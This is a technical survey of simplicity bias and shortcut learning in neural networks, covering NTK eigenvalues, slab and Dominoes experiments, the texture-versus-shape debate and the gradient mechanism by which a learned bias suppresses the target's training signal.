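When the input is a string of bits, each +1 or −1, any attribute with two values can be written as a sum of products of bits. Its *degree* is the number of bits in the longest product. The *parity* of four bits is the single product $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, so it has degree 4. Knowing three of the four bits gives no information about the parity, since the last bit can still reverse it. Likewise, knowing nine bits gives no information about a ten-bit parity. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) used the four-bit parity as a simple bias attribute and the ten-bit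 parity as a complex target attribute.

Degree does not measure whether a function has useful partial solutions. Qiu and colleagues also studied *staircase* functions. A three-bit staircase gives +1 when $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ is positive and −1 otherwise. It has degree 3, like a three-bit parity, but $x_1$ alone matches the staircase on three quarters of all strings and the parity on only half. A network can therefore learn the staircase one term at a time. According to Qiu and colleagues, the computation needed grows polynomially with the degree for staircases and exponentially for parities.

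A related measure, *sensitivity*, separates the two. It is the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all strings. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes it as a common measure of simplicity for Boolean functions. Sensitivity is 3 for the three-bit parity, 2 for the staircase and 1.5 for a majority vote of three bits, although all three functions have degree 3.

### Eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel

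The neural tangent kernel describes how training samples influence each other. In a very wide network, these influences hardly change during training, so they can be written as a fixed matrix *K* with one entry for each pair of training samples. With squared-error loss, the errors *y* − *f* then shrink at a rate given by *K* times the errors.

An *eigenvector* of *K* is a pattern across the samples that *K* only rescales, and the scaling factor λ is its *eigenvalue*. If the errors follow such a pattern, training shrinks them without changing the pattern. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give the result for a network whose outputs start at zero:

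$$\langle v_i,\, y-f\rangle = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i,\, y\rangle$$

The angle brackets measure how much of the pattern $v_i$ a list contains. The error in a pattern shrinks faster when its eigenvalue is larger. If two patterns have eigenvalues 10 and 1, the second still has 63% of its error left when the first has 1%. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that the error of wide networks splits into patterns that shrink during training at rates set by their eigenvalues.

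The two-weight model shows what these patterns can look like. With $b_c$ = 1, $b_s$ = 2 and *r* = 0.95, its two eigenvalues, averaged over samples, are 4.84 and 0.16. The corresponding patterns are proportional to

$$0.42\,y + 1.81\,a \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.91\,y - 0.85\,a$$

The pattern with the large eigenvalue has the sign of the bias attribute *a* on every sample. The other pattern is almost zero on aligned samples, where *y* = *a*, and large on conflicting ones. The classifier therefore learns to follow the bias about 31 times faster than it learns to correct its predictions on the conflicting samples, which is consistent with the two loss curves.

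For strings of independent random bits, the eigenvalues reproduce the ranking by degree. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, proved that every parity is an eigenfunction (the counterpart of an eigenvector for a distribution of inputs) and that its eigenvalue depends only on the number of bits. The eigenvalue never increases with length among parities with an even number of bits, or among those with an odd number. In this approximation, a four-bit parity is therefore never slower to learn than a ten-bit one, though the theorem doesn't guarantee the same for three bits against four.

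Real images have much more variation in some directions than in others, so amplification also matters. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, combined the two effects in one approximate formula. They split the pixel data into uncorrelated directions with variances $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \ldots$ A feature that is a polynomial with power $\alpha_i$ in direction *i* then has the eigenvalue

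$$\lambda = c_{\ell}\,\gamma_1^{\alpha_1}\gamma_2^{\alpha_2}\cdots, \qquad \ell = \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\cdots$$

where the coefficient $c_\ell$ depends on the network and the total degree. For example, suppose that two directions have variances 0.4 and 0.1 and that every $c_\ell$ is 1. A linear feature of the weaker direction has eigenvalue 0.1, while a quadratic feature of the stronger one has eigenvalue 0.4² = 0.16. The kernel ranks the quadratic feature as easier, although it needs more linear pieces and has a higher degree.

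The formula uses only the data's covariances and the form of the kernel, so researchers can evaluate it before training a network. It matched the eigenvalues of several kernels on three image collections, and fully connected networks trained on one of those collections learned the polynomials in the predicted order. The formula does not cover convolutional networks, which are the usual choice for images. To compare how easy "shape" and "colour" are to learn, a researcher would still have to express each as a combination of these polynomials.

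### Why a nonlinear layer creates an availability bias

If an input doubles in size, a linear classifier can halve the weight and produce the same output, so amplification does not necessarily affect a trained network. Hermann and colleagues found that amplification had relatively little effect on linear networks, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a bias towards the amplified attribute.

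Their explanation uses the kernel of a wide two-layer network trained on two classes, each clustered almost to a single point. Without a nonlinearity, this kernel has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Every prediction is then a multiple of the same function, so rescaling an attribute changes the size of the output but not its pattern. With ReLU units, the kernel has two nonzero eigenvalues, each with its own function, and rescaling an attribute changes the mixture of the two functions. The pattern is more sensitive to the attribute with the larger product *aμ*, where *a* is the amplification and *μ* increases with predictivity. If two attributes are equally predictive, the more amplified one has more influence.

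The theorem establishes the direction of the bias better than its size. It relies on a quadratic approximation to the ReLU kernel, and the two attributes first differ in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so a small rescaling should have a tiny effect.

The linear result does not contradict the two-weight model, which is also linear but learns an amplified bias first, because the two describe different situations. The model describes the order of learning on data that include conflicting samples. When each class is almost a point, the two attributes nearly always agree, so there are almost no conflicting samples to learn late.

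Lim and colleagues object to the assumption of tight clusters, since real images of one kind vary a lot. They analysed a linear network trained on several clusters of samples with substantial spread. Suppose that two clusters lie in perpendicular directions, each at distance 1 from the origin, with a variance of 0.1 within each cluster. If one cluster contains 95% of the samples and the other 5%, the eigenvalues for the two directions are

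$$0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15$$

The classifier learns the larger cluster's direction seven times faster, only because more samples lie along it. Even a linear network can favour an attribute permanently. With squared-error loss, the final weights are 0.90 for the larger cluster's direction and 0.33 for the smaller one's, whereas both would be 1 if the clusters had no spread.

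### Measuring availability in a real network

Lim and colleagues also turned the eigenvalues into a score for any way of labelling the training samples. If *g* lists the labels that an attribute would assign, its availability is

$$A(K,g) = \frac{g^{\top}Kg}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the overall size of the kernel matrix. The score is high when *g* consists mostly of patterns with large eigenvalues. They computed *K* from a real network at intervals during training, using 500 training images.

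On a two-class Coloured MNIST with *r* = 0.95, colour scored an average of 0.098 higher than the true label. In another version of MNIST, the bias was a patch in the corner of the image, and its availability rose as the patch grew from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels, as amplification would predict.

The Waterbirds result is weaker. The average gap with cross-entropy loss was only 0.015, smaller than the reported spread of 0.045 across five runs. Lim and colleagues also chose the bias label that best matched the trained network's test predictions, rather than using the background. That label was "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water. Because the label was chosen to match the network's predictions, its score cannot independently explain what the network learned.

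Lim and colleagues scored the background alone using a network without pretraining and birds shrunk by 40%. The background was less available than the true label, yet the network's final predictions were closer to the background label. They attribute the background's lower availability to the excess of landbirds, because the network first learned to answer "landbird" every time, and that constant answer is closer to the true label than to the background label.

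They also found that the measured availability of a bias rises with its correlation with the true label, and concluded that a stronger correlation makes a bias easier to learn. Part of the rise probably comes from the formula itself. In the two-weight model with $b_c$ = 1 and $b_s$ = 2, increasing *r* from 0.5 to 0.95 raises the availability of the bias from 0.97 to 0.99, even though the bias is exactly as hard to extract from the input as before. The target's availability rises far more, from 0.24 to 0.88, because the target label now mostly matches the easy bias label. The score therefore mixes availability with predictivity, the two properties Hermann and colleagues had set out to separate. Computing it on data where the attributes are independent would avoid this problem.

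### Where the measures agree and disagree

| Measure | Available before training? | Usable on photographs? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | yes, for constructed data | no | size of the signal |
| Decodability from an untrained network | yes | yes | speed of learning |
| Amplification and nesting | yes, set by the experimenter | only roughly, such as by area | how the two trade off |
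| Boolean degree | yes, for constructed data | no | useful partial solutions |
| Kernel eigenvalues | yes, from the initial network | yes | changes in the kernel during training |

The measures that work on pictures all rank colour as easier to learn than shape in the images tested. Decodability gives this ranking in Hermann and Lampinen's images, and kernel availability gives it in Coloured MNIST. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) measures the smallest network that can learn each attribute, and reports 1,200 parameters for colour and 17,600 for shape. On constructed data, a linear feature is easier than an XOR when measured by linear pieces, degree or decodability.

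The measures give different results when a feature is simple in form but faint, or complex but strong, as in the example with variances 0.4 and 0.1. The initial kernel can also make a staircase look harder to learn than it is. In the kernel equation, the error on each pattern shrinks independently, so learning $x_1$ does not speed up learning $x_1x_2$. But a real network changes its hidden layers as it trains and can build on the terms it has already learned.

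### Why "simple" depends on the network and the encoding

Changing the input format can make a hard attribute easy. In one three-slab feature *z*, one class lies near −1 and 1 and the other near 0. Separating the classes takes two thresholds on *z*, but only one if the input contains *z*² instead. Similarly, a ten-bit parity becomes linear if one extra input contains the product of the ten bits.

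Whether a change of format affects how easy an attribute is to learn depends on the architecture. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way doesn't affect the kernels that Karkada and colleagues studied, so digit shape stays exactly as easy to learn. These include the kernels of wide fully connected networks. A convolutional network, however, relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which the shuffle destroys.

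The preference for simple functions also depends on the nonlinearity. Yang and Salman found a strong preference for low-degree functions in shallow networks with ReLU units. But in a 32-layer network with an S-shaped nonlinearity and large random weights, all the odd-degree eigenvalues were equal, so there was no preference for simpler functions among those of odd degree. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Neural Redshift* by sampling networks with random weights. They found that ReLU units, layer normalisation and residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) favour simple functions, while several other nonlinearities produce complex ones when the weights are large. Three measures of complexity were closely correlated in these networks, which supports Paren's guess that definitions often agree.

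Paren compared fully connected networks with Transformers on parities of different lengths. The Transformers were more robust to noisy labels but more sensitive to the length of the parity. The models also differed in size and training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) gives a more extreme example from theory. It proves that a randomly initialised Transformer, given long enough inputs, computes a function with at least one input string where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. A function that copies the first bit has no such string, since flipping that bit always changes the output. The paper predicts that Transformers will be effectively unable to learn this function, although it has degree 1 and a boundary with a single linear piece.

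Even with a fixed architecture and input format, how easy an attribute is to learn depends on the starting weights. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in a dataset where 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. When the network started from random weights, the colour-based shortcut label was more available than the true label, and the network's predictions depended on it. When the network started from ImageNet weights, which already encode much about cats and dogs, the true label was more available throughout training, and the predictions depended on that label instead.

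## How far networks ignore the harder attribute

A network may rely only slightly more on an easier attribute than on a harder one, or it may use the easier one alone. On the coloured digits, even at *r* = 0.99, the network that Nam and colleagues trained got 44.8% of new conflicting digits right, so it must have used shape to some extent. Also in 2020, Shah and colleagues found that networks relied entirely on the simplest feature in datasets designed to test for this.

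### The randomisation test

In most of these datasets, every feature matches the label in every sample (*r* = 1), so test accuracy doesn't show which feature a network uses. Shah and colleagues therefore randomise one feature at a time in the test data. They replace its value in each sample with the value from another sample chosen at random, regardless of label, and leave the rest of the input unchanged. In a Dominoes image, for example, they can swap the digit for one from another image and keep the vehicle. The digit still looks normal but no longer carries any information about the label. If the two classes are equally common, a network that depends only on the digit drops to 50% accuracy, while one that ignores the digit is unaffected.

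Accuracy alone may not show that a classifier relies weakly on the complex feature. Suppose its score is 2*s* + *c*, where the simple feature *s* and the complex feature *c* are each +1 or −1. If *s* is randomized while *c* still matches the label, the sign of the score follows *s*, so accuracy is 50%. But positive samples score 3 or −1 and negative samples score 1 or −3, so a positive sample outscores a negative one in three out of four pairs. Shah and colleagues therefore also report an AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank positive samples above negative ones. It is 1.0 for a perfect ranking, about 0.5 for a useless one, and about 0.8 in this example.

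Randomising *c* instead leaves both accuracy and AUC perfect, even though the classifier does use *c*. An AUC of 1.0 after randomising the complex features is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores them, much weaker than an AUC of 0.5 after randomising the simple feature. Shah and colleagues also compared the networks' logits before and after randomisation, which would directly reveal a small contribution from *c*.

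### One simple feature against many slabs

The main synthetic dataset has 50 features per sample. One is linear, so a single threshold separates the classes, and the other 49 are five-slab features, which need four thresholds each. A random rotation mixes the features, so no input contains just one of them. In a second dataset, the simplest feature is five-slab and the other 49 are seven-slab. The table gives the AUCs for these two datasets and for the Dominoes images, which the paper calls MNIST-CIFAR.

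| Simple feature | Complex features | AUC, simple feature randomised | AUC, complex features randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 49 five-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| five-slab | 49 seven-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| digit | vehicle | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The slab results come from small fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. When Shah and colleagues randomised all the complex features at once, the logits of a fully connected network hardly changed. The second dataset contains no linear feature, so the networks must favour the simplest feature present.

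A fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units still relied on a single linear feature and ignored 249 complex ones. The networks were able to learn the slabs, because they reached 100% accuracy using them when the linear feature was removed and the number of samples stayed the same.

The outcome was also the same with three optimisers, four activation functions, dropout (which switches off random units during training), weight decay, and initial weights scaled by factors from 0.1 to 10. However, all four activation functions are common. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* attributes the simplicity bias to particular design choices, above all the activation function, so a less common one might have changed the result.

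The starting weights did matter when they already encoded the slabs. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on seven-slabs alone, then mixed its weights with random ones and continued training on data that included a linear feature. If at least half of the mixture was random, the final network relied only on the linear feature. With a larger share of trained weights, it still relied partly on the slabs. Even with no random weights mixed in, it also began to use the linear feature.

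Shah and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different kind of test, searching for one small change to the input that would fool a network on as many samples as possible. For networks trained on the linear feature and five-slab features, 99.6% of the change fell on the linear feature. A classifier that used all 50 features would be much harder to fool, because an attacker would have to alter many of them together. They also proved that a network with one hidden layer ignores a three-slab feature in a simplified version of this dataset.

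These experiments show which feature the networks used, but not that relying on it was a mistake on the training data. At *r* = 1 there are no conflicting samples, so a network can classify every training sample correctly using only the linear feature, and learning a second one would improve its training performance little.

### Digits above vehicles

The MNIST-CIFAR experiment extends the test to pictures and standard image networks. Shah and colleagues trained MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on the original Dominoes images, with zeros above cars and ones above trucks. Randomising the vehicle left the AUC at 1.0, while randomising the digit reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.52. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle half alone, so the networks could have used the vehicles. With ones and fours as the digits, or planes and ships as the vehicles, randomising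 the digit gave AUCs of 0.50 to 0.54, so any contribution from the vehicle was very small.

The digit and the vehicle match the label equally often, but a network can classify the digit more reliably. A zero is almost impossible to confuse with a one, whereas a network that uses only the vehicle gets about one new image in 20 wrong. Relying on the digit is therefore more accurate on new images from the same source. That does not explain why the vehicle has practically no influence, since a classifier could use it to become more confident when the two halves agree.

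Similar images are now a standard test for networks that learn without labels. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) trained such networks on images that each combined a digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and gave some of the networks one half of the image as extra information during training. Supplying the digit appeared to make ordinary methods concentrate on digits even more, and accuracy fell further when the digit was randomised. Supplying the photograph seemed to guide the network towards more complex features. Networks trained without labels therefore also neglect the harder attribute, and extra information during training can increase or reduce that neglect.

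*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) limits the original finding. It treats the largest components in the spectrum of a network's weights as the most important features, and reports that this generally makes it possible to find networks that use the vehicle half. The architectures can therefore represent a solution that uses the vehicle, but ordinary training does not find it.

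### Ensembles and adversarial training

An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained networks, which helps when the networks make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on data containing only five-slab features, with so few samples that single networks reached only about 75% accuracy. Different networks happened to learn different slabs, and combining five or ten of them raised accuracy by roughly 15 or 20 points.

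They then used a linear feature with *r* = 0.75 alongside a perfectly reliable seven-slab feature. Every network learned the linear feature and none learned the slabs, so they all misclassified the same samples. Averaging them in ensembles of three, five and ten therefore left accuracy at 75%.

Adversarial training is a more direct attempt to force a network to use more features. At each step, an algorithm alters the training inputs, within a fixed limit, to maximize the loss, and the network trains on the altered inputs. Shah and colleagues built a dataset with ten five-slab and ten seven-slab features. The five-slab features were simpler but had narrower gaps between the classes. A classifier using only the five-slab features could withstand changes of size up to 0.30, while one using all 20 could withstand changes up to 0.62. Training against changes larger than 0.30 can therefore succeed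 only if the network uses the seven-slab features.

Networks with 1,000 units per layer withstood changes of up to 0.25 by combining several five-slabs. They did not rely on the seven-slabs, since randomising those had no effect. Above 0.30, training failed and the networks' accuracy was 50%, so the results in that range reflect a failure of optimisation and are not evidence of a preference for simple features.

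On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered images from about 0% to between 98% and 99%, but the networks still ignored the vehicle. This was perhaps a poor test, because changing each pixel by up to 0.3 leaves a black-and-white digit readable but can obscure most of the detail in a small photograph. Training against such changes therefore probably strengthens a network's tendency to rely on the digit.

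The table for this experiment also appears to contain a labelling error. It lists accuracies of about 50% under "CIFAR10-randomized", which would mean the networks relied on the vehicle. This contradicts the paper's text and its other results. The figures would make sense if Shah and colleagues had randomised the digit instead.

### When the easy feature is less reliable

A network that ignores a complex feature loses no accuracy on data from the same source if the simple feature is at least as reliable, but it does lose accuracy if the complex feature is more reliable. Shah and colleagues tested the second case with the noisy linear feature, which was uninformative in 10% of samples and therefore had *r* = 0.95. The other 49 features were seven-slabs, each of which predicted the label perfectly.

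Fully connected networks trained on 40,000 of these samples reached between 94.0% and 94.9% test accuracy, about the maximum possible from the linear feature alone. Randomising that feature lowered accuracy to 50%. Networks trained on the same number of samples without the linear feature reached almost 100% accuracy. To rule out poor settings as the cause, Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each network size, with up to 10 million updates.

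The linear feature misclassifies about 2,000 training samples, so a network using only that feature would have stopped at 95% training accuracy. The networks reached between 98.4% and 99.9%, which means they fitted most of these samples. Since they made no measurable use of the slabs, they must have memorised the samples individually, even though a general rule based on the slabs would have covered all of them.

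This is the best evidence in the paper that the bias can harm ordinary generalisation, but the check on sample size is a little lenient. The networks that learned the slabs did so from 40,000 samples, whereas a network that has learned the linear feature already classifies 36,000 of the samples correctly, and only the 4,000 ambiguous ones require anything more. Shah and colleagues do not report whether 4,000 samples would be enough to learn a seven-slab feature from scratch.

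Hermann and Lampinen found a similar preference in 2020 with 32-bit strings. Half of each string held an easy feature that a linear classifier can extract, and the other half held a hard one that requires computing an exclusive-or. They fixed the hard feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the easy feature's from 0.5 to 1. To measure how much a five-layer network relied on each feature, they tested it on strings in which the other feature no longer predicted the label.

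When the easy feature was barely predictive, the network used the hard one. As *r* increased, the network switched to the easy feature. At *r* = 0.8 it already relied more on the easy feature, although the hard one was still right more often.

The preference is harder to judge because the training set contained only 256 strings. In principle that is enough to rank the two rules. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 67 of the strings, and the hard rule is right on about 46 of those, so a learner that already knew both rules would choose the hard one. But the network has to discover the exclusive-or from the same 256 strings, and an imperfectly learned version may be right on fewer than 80% of new strings. The easy feature would then be the better choice in practice. Marty and colleagues argued more generally that scarce data can favour a shortcut.

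A fair test must therefore show that a network can learn the hard feature well by itself from the available samples. Paren's comparison shows that this varies by architecture. More data steadily helped fully connected networks learn long parities, but Transformers still had difficulty with them. A Transformer's failure to use a long parity is therefore not, on its own, evidence that an easier feature displaced it. Paren also describes work by Peters and colleagues (2026), who constructed datasets with noisy labels that Transformers fail to learn because of an extreme simplicity bias.

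In all these datasets, the simple rule is inferior to a complex one by design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* points out that networks work well on a wide range of real data, so their preference for simplicity must suit such data on average. The slab experiments show how bad the exceptions can be, but not how common they are.

### Reliance compared with the best possible classifier

Using an easy attribute is not always an error, because even an ideal classifier would give it some weight if it carried information that the harder one lacks. Hermann and colleagues (2023) therefore measured only how much more a network relies on the easy attribute than is statistically optimal.

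In their synthetic data, every sample has a shortcut value $z_s$ and a core value $z_c$. Within each class these follow bell curves with variance 1 and a correlation σ of 0.6, centred on $y\mu_s$ and $y\mu_c$. The sign of the core value matches the label in 90% of samples, and the sign of the shortcut value matches it in a share *r* that the experimenters vary. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, gives the best classifier for such data. Its weights are proportional to

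$$w_s \propto \mu_s - \sigma\mu_c, \qquad w_c \propto \mu_c - \sigma\mu_s$$

At *r* = 0.85, the centres are $\mu_s$ = 1.04 and $\mu_c$ = 1.28, so the optimal classifier weights the core value about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut. Below *r* ≈ 0.78, the optimal shortcut weight becomes negative, because the shortcut then helps mainly by cancelling the noise it shares with the core value.

To measure what a trained network does, Hermann and colleagues give it 900 combinations of the two values, evenly spaced on a grid. Writing the prediction ŷ as +1 or −1, its reliance on the shortcut is

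$$\text{reliance} = \left|\text{mean of } \hat{y}\,\text{sign}(z_s)\right| - \left|\text{mean of } \hat{y}\,\text{sign}(z_c)\right|$$

Reliance equals 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core value. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier. In the example with *r* = 0.85, the optimal reliance is −0.67. A network that relied equally on both values would have a reliance of 0 and a shortcut bias of 0.67.

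Hermann and colleagues then varied availability separately by changing the size of each value's signal in the input (its amplification). When both values were equally predictive, an eight-layer network relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut even when the core value was more predictive. Placing the core value under more nonlinear layers than the shortcut also biased the network toward the shortcut.

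Small samples are a less convincing explanation here than in the 32-bit task. In the amplification experiments, Hermann and colleagues fitted the optimal classifier to the same 100-dimensional inputs as the network, so the 3,200 training samples were enough for a simple statistical method. Short training might explain part of the bias, since the networks trained for only about 5,000 steps. In some experiments the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large as the target's, and in the two-weight model the speed of learning depends on the square of that ratio, or 4,096. However, linear networks were much less biased than nonlinear ones under matched conditions, so slow learning of a faint signal cannot be the whole explanation.

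The same design works with images of a circle and a square, where the shortcut value sets the circle's colour, the core value sets the square's colour, and area replaces amplification. ResNet-18's shortcut bias increased as the circle grew from the same size as the square to five times as large, even though the two colours were equally predictive. When the circle was four times as large, the network was biased towards its colour even when that colour was less predictive than the square's. Both attributes are colours, so this result cannot be due to one kind of attribute being simpler than the other.

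They also trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds photographs. The bird matched the label in 99% of the images, and the background matched it in a share *r* that they varied. As *r* increased, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell on images where they conflicted. Both changes were much larger than for the optimal classifier. Results were similar on CelebA photographs, with "attractive" as the target attribute and "smiling" as the bias.

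The comparison is less fair on photographs, because the optimal classifier receives the attributes themselves, while the network must infer them from pixels. The Waterbirds training set had only 1,200 images, and the network started from random weights. If the network could identify the type of bird correctly 75% of the time and the background matched the label 90% of the time, following the background would be correct more often when the two conflicted. Some of the apparent excess reliance on the background may therefore be reasonable for a network that recognises birds poorly. The experiments that made the background less available, such as by removing patches or colour, avoid this problem because they compare networks with one another.

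### Do image networks ignore shape in favour of texture?

In the best-known claim of this kind about natural images, Geirhos and colleagues argued that networks trained on ImageNet classify objects by texture, whereas people use shape. Their evidence came from *cue-conflict* images, in which an algorithm called style transfer combines the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. The shape-bias score is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture in 70% to 80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

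That score partly measures area, because style transfer covers the whole picture with the texture, background included, while the shape occupies only part of it. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, this amplifies the texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* tested this by removing the texture from the background. This raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images would have, a method meant to teach networks to use shape.

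Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, replaced the forced choice with a test closer to randomisation, in which they weakened one attribute at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted global shape, and a 6 × 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images, which came from 16 broad categories.

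| Viewer | Texture reduced | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| CLIP (trained on images and captions) | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when fine texture was removed, but almost three quarters when shuffling broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The preference also varies with the subject matter. ResNet-50s trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

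The numbers for texture and local shape are not directly comparable, because the transformations differ in strength. In the same paper's measurements, a filter of nearly the same strength left about 52% of the texture information, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape information. A stronger filter might have produced a larger drop for texture. The test also doesn't show which attribute a network would follow when shape and texture conflict. A network that can use either may lose little accuracy when one is removed, even if it always follows texture in a conflict. The results therefore refute the idea that these networks depend on texture alone, but the networks may still have a weaker preference for texture.

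Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the original test. Many of its images are hard to recognise, and human viewers agreed much less about the textures than about the shapes. The score also doesn't show how well a network recognises either attribute, so a network with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they identified the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. Limiting the answers to the classes in the test raised these figures to 20% and 30%. Judging from those averages, this change alone lowers texture's share of the correct answers from 84% to 60%.

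Kim and colleagues instead test shape and texture separately, using images in which only one of the two is clear. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, averaged 46% accuracy on the shape images and 63% on the texture images. The two sets show different kinds of object, so the gap may partly reflect which objects are easier to recognise. But 46% is hundreds of times better than guessing, whereas the MNIST-CIFAR networks did no better than chance when only the vehicle was informative.

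## How a learned bias weakens the training signal for the target

Image networks can learn the vehicles in Dominoes images when no digit is present, but they ignore the vehicles when there is one, so the digit must interfere with learning the vehicle. The cross-entropy gradient provides a simple mechanism for this interference. A sample that the network already classifies confidently contributes almost nothing to any weight update, and once the network has learned an easy bias, it classifies nearly every aligned sample confidently.

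### The signal left for the target

Consider a two-class network that has learned only the bias attribute *a*, which is +1 or −1. Its logit is *ga* for some number *g*, so aligned samples have margin *g* and conflicting samples have margin −*g*. The average loss is lowest when the pulls of the two groups on *g* cancel:

$$\frac{r}{1+e^{g}} = \frac{1-r}{1+e^{-g}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g = \log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

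At *r* = 0.99 this gives 4.6, the value at which the single colour weight stopped growing in the example with 100 digits. No classifier that uses only the bias can reach a lower loss. The network now assigns a probability of exactly *r* to the label the bias indicates, so its prediction error, 1 − $p_y$, is 1 − *r* on every aligned sample and *r* on every conflicting one.

Now add a weight for the target attribute, starting at zero. Every sample pulls this weight upwards with a strength equal to its prediction error, so the average pull is

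$$r(1-r) + (1-r)r = 2r(1-r)$$

If the bias carried no information (*r* = 0.5), every error would be ½, and so would the average training signal for the target. The correlation therefore reduces that signal to a fraction 4*r*(1 − *r*) of what it would otherwise be.

| *r* | Bias-only logit | Error on aligned samples | Error on conflicting samples | Signal left for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
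| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 1 | grows without limit | approaches 0 | no such samples | approaches 0 |

The two terms in the sum are equal, so the few conflicting samples supply half of the remaining signal. In a set of 60,000 images with *r* = 0.99, each of the 59,400 aligned images contributes 0.01 and each of the 600 conflicting images contributes 0.99, so each group contributes 594 in total.

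Qiu and colleagues derived the factor 4*r*(1 − *r*) in 2024 for a network with one hidden layer, in which some neurons have reached the bias-only optimum and the output of the rest is still close to zero. Their proof shows that the factor is a ratio, so at *r* = 0.99 the target's gradient falls to 4% of its value when the bias and target are uncorrelated. Their summary describes the gradient as 4*r*(1 − *r*) "smaller", which could be misread as a reduction of only 4%. The factor changes little near *r* = 0.5 and falls steeply near 1, which fits their experiments on Boolean functions, where training time rose notably only from about *r* = 0.8.

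With ten classes, less of the signal remains. If the conflicting colours are evenly spread, the best colour-only classifier gives the colour's usual digit a probability of *r* and each of the other nine digits (1 − *r*)/9. By the same calculation, the signal is then 11% as strong at *r* = 0.95, and 2.2% as strong at *r* = 0.99, as it is when colours are unrelated to the digits.

Larger steps would not fully compensate for the weaker pull, because stochastic gradient descent estimates it from small batches. At *r* = 0.99 in the two-class case, the average pull falls to 4% of its uncorrelated value, but the typical (root-mean-square) size of one sample's contribution falls only to 20%. Estimating the pull on a faint target feature as accurately as in the uncorrelated case therefore requires a batch about 25 times as large. A batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of containing no conflicting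 samples.

The calculation also suggests why a benign bias does little harm. A network that learns the target first can classify every sample correctly, so its errors shrink on both aligned and conflicting samples, leaving little signal for learning the bias. In this account, availability matters because it helps determine which attribute the network learns first.

### How the signal changes as the network learns the target

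The factor 4*r*(1 − *r*) applies just before the network starts to learn the target. Suppose learning the target later adds a margin *c* to every sample, while the bias part of the network keeps adjusting to its best value. We can then use Qiu and colleagues' loss for this stage to calculate the remaining signal as a fraction of the signal in a network trained on uncorrelated data with the same *c*. At *r* = 0.99, this fraction rises from 4% at *c* = 0 to 12% at *c* = 2, and approaches 20% as *c* grows. In general, the limit is $2\sqrt{r(1-r)}$, the square root of the initial factor.

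Over the same range, the best margin for the bias falls from 4.6 to 2.9 and then towards 2.3. Qiu and colleagues write that this margin tends to zero as *c* grows without limit, but under their loss function it tends to ½ log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), which is half the starting value and the same limit as in the two-weight model.

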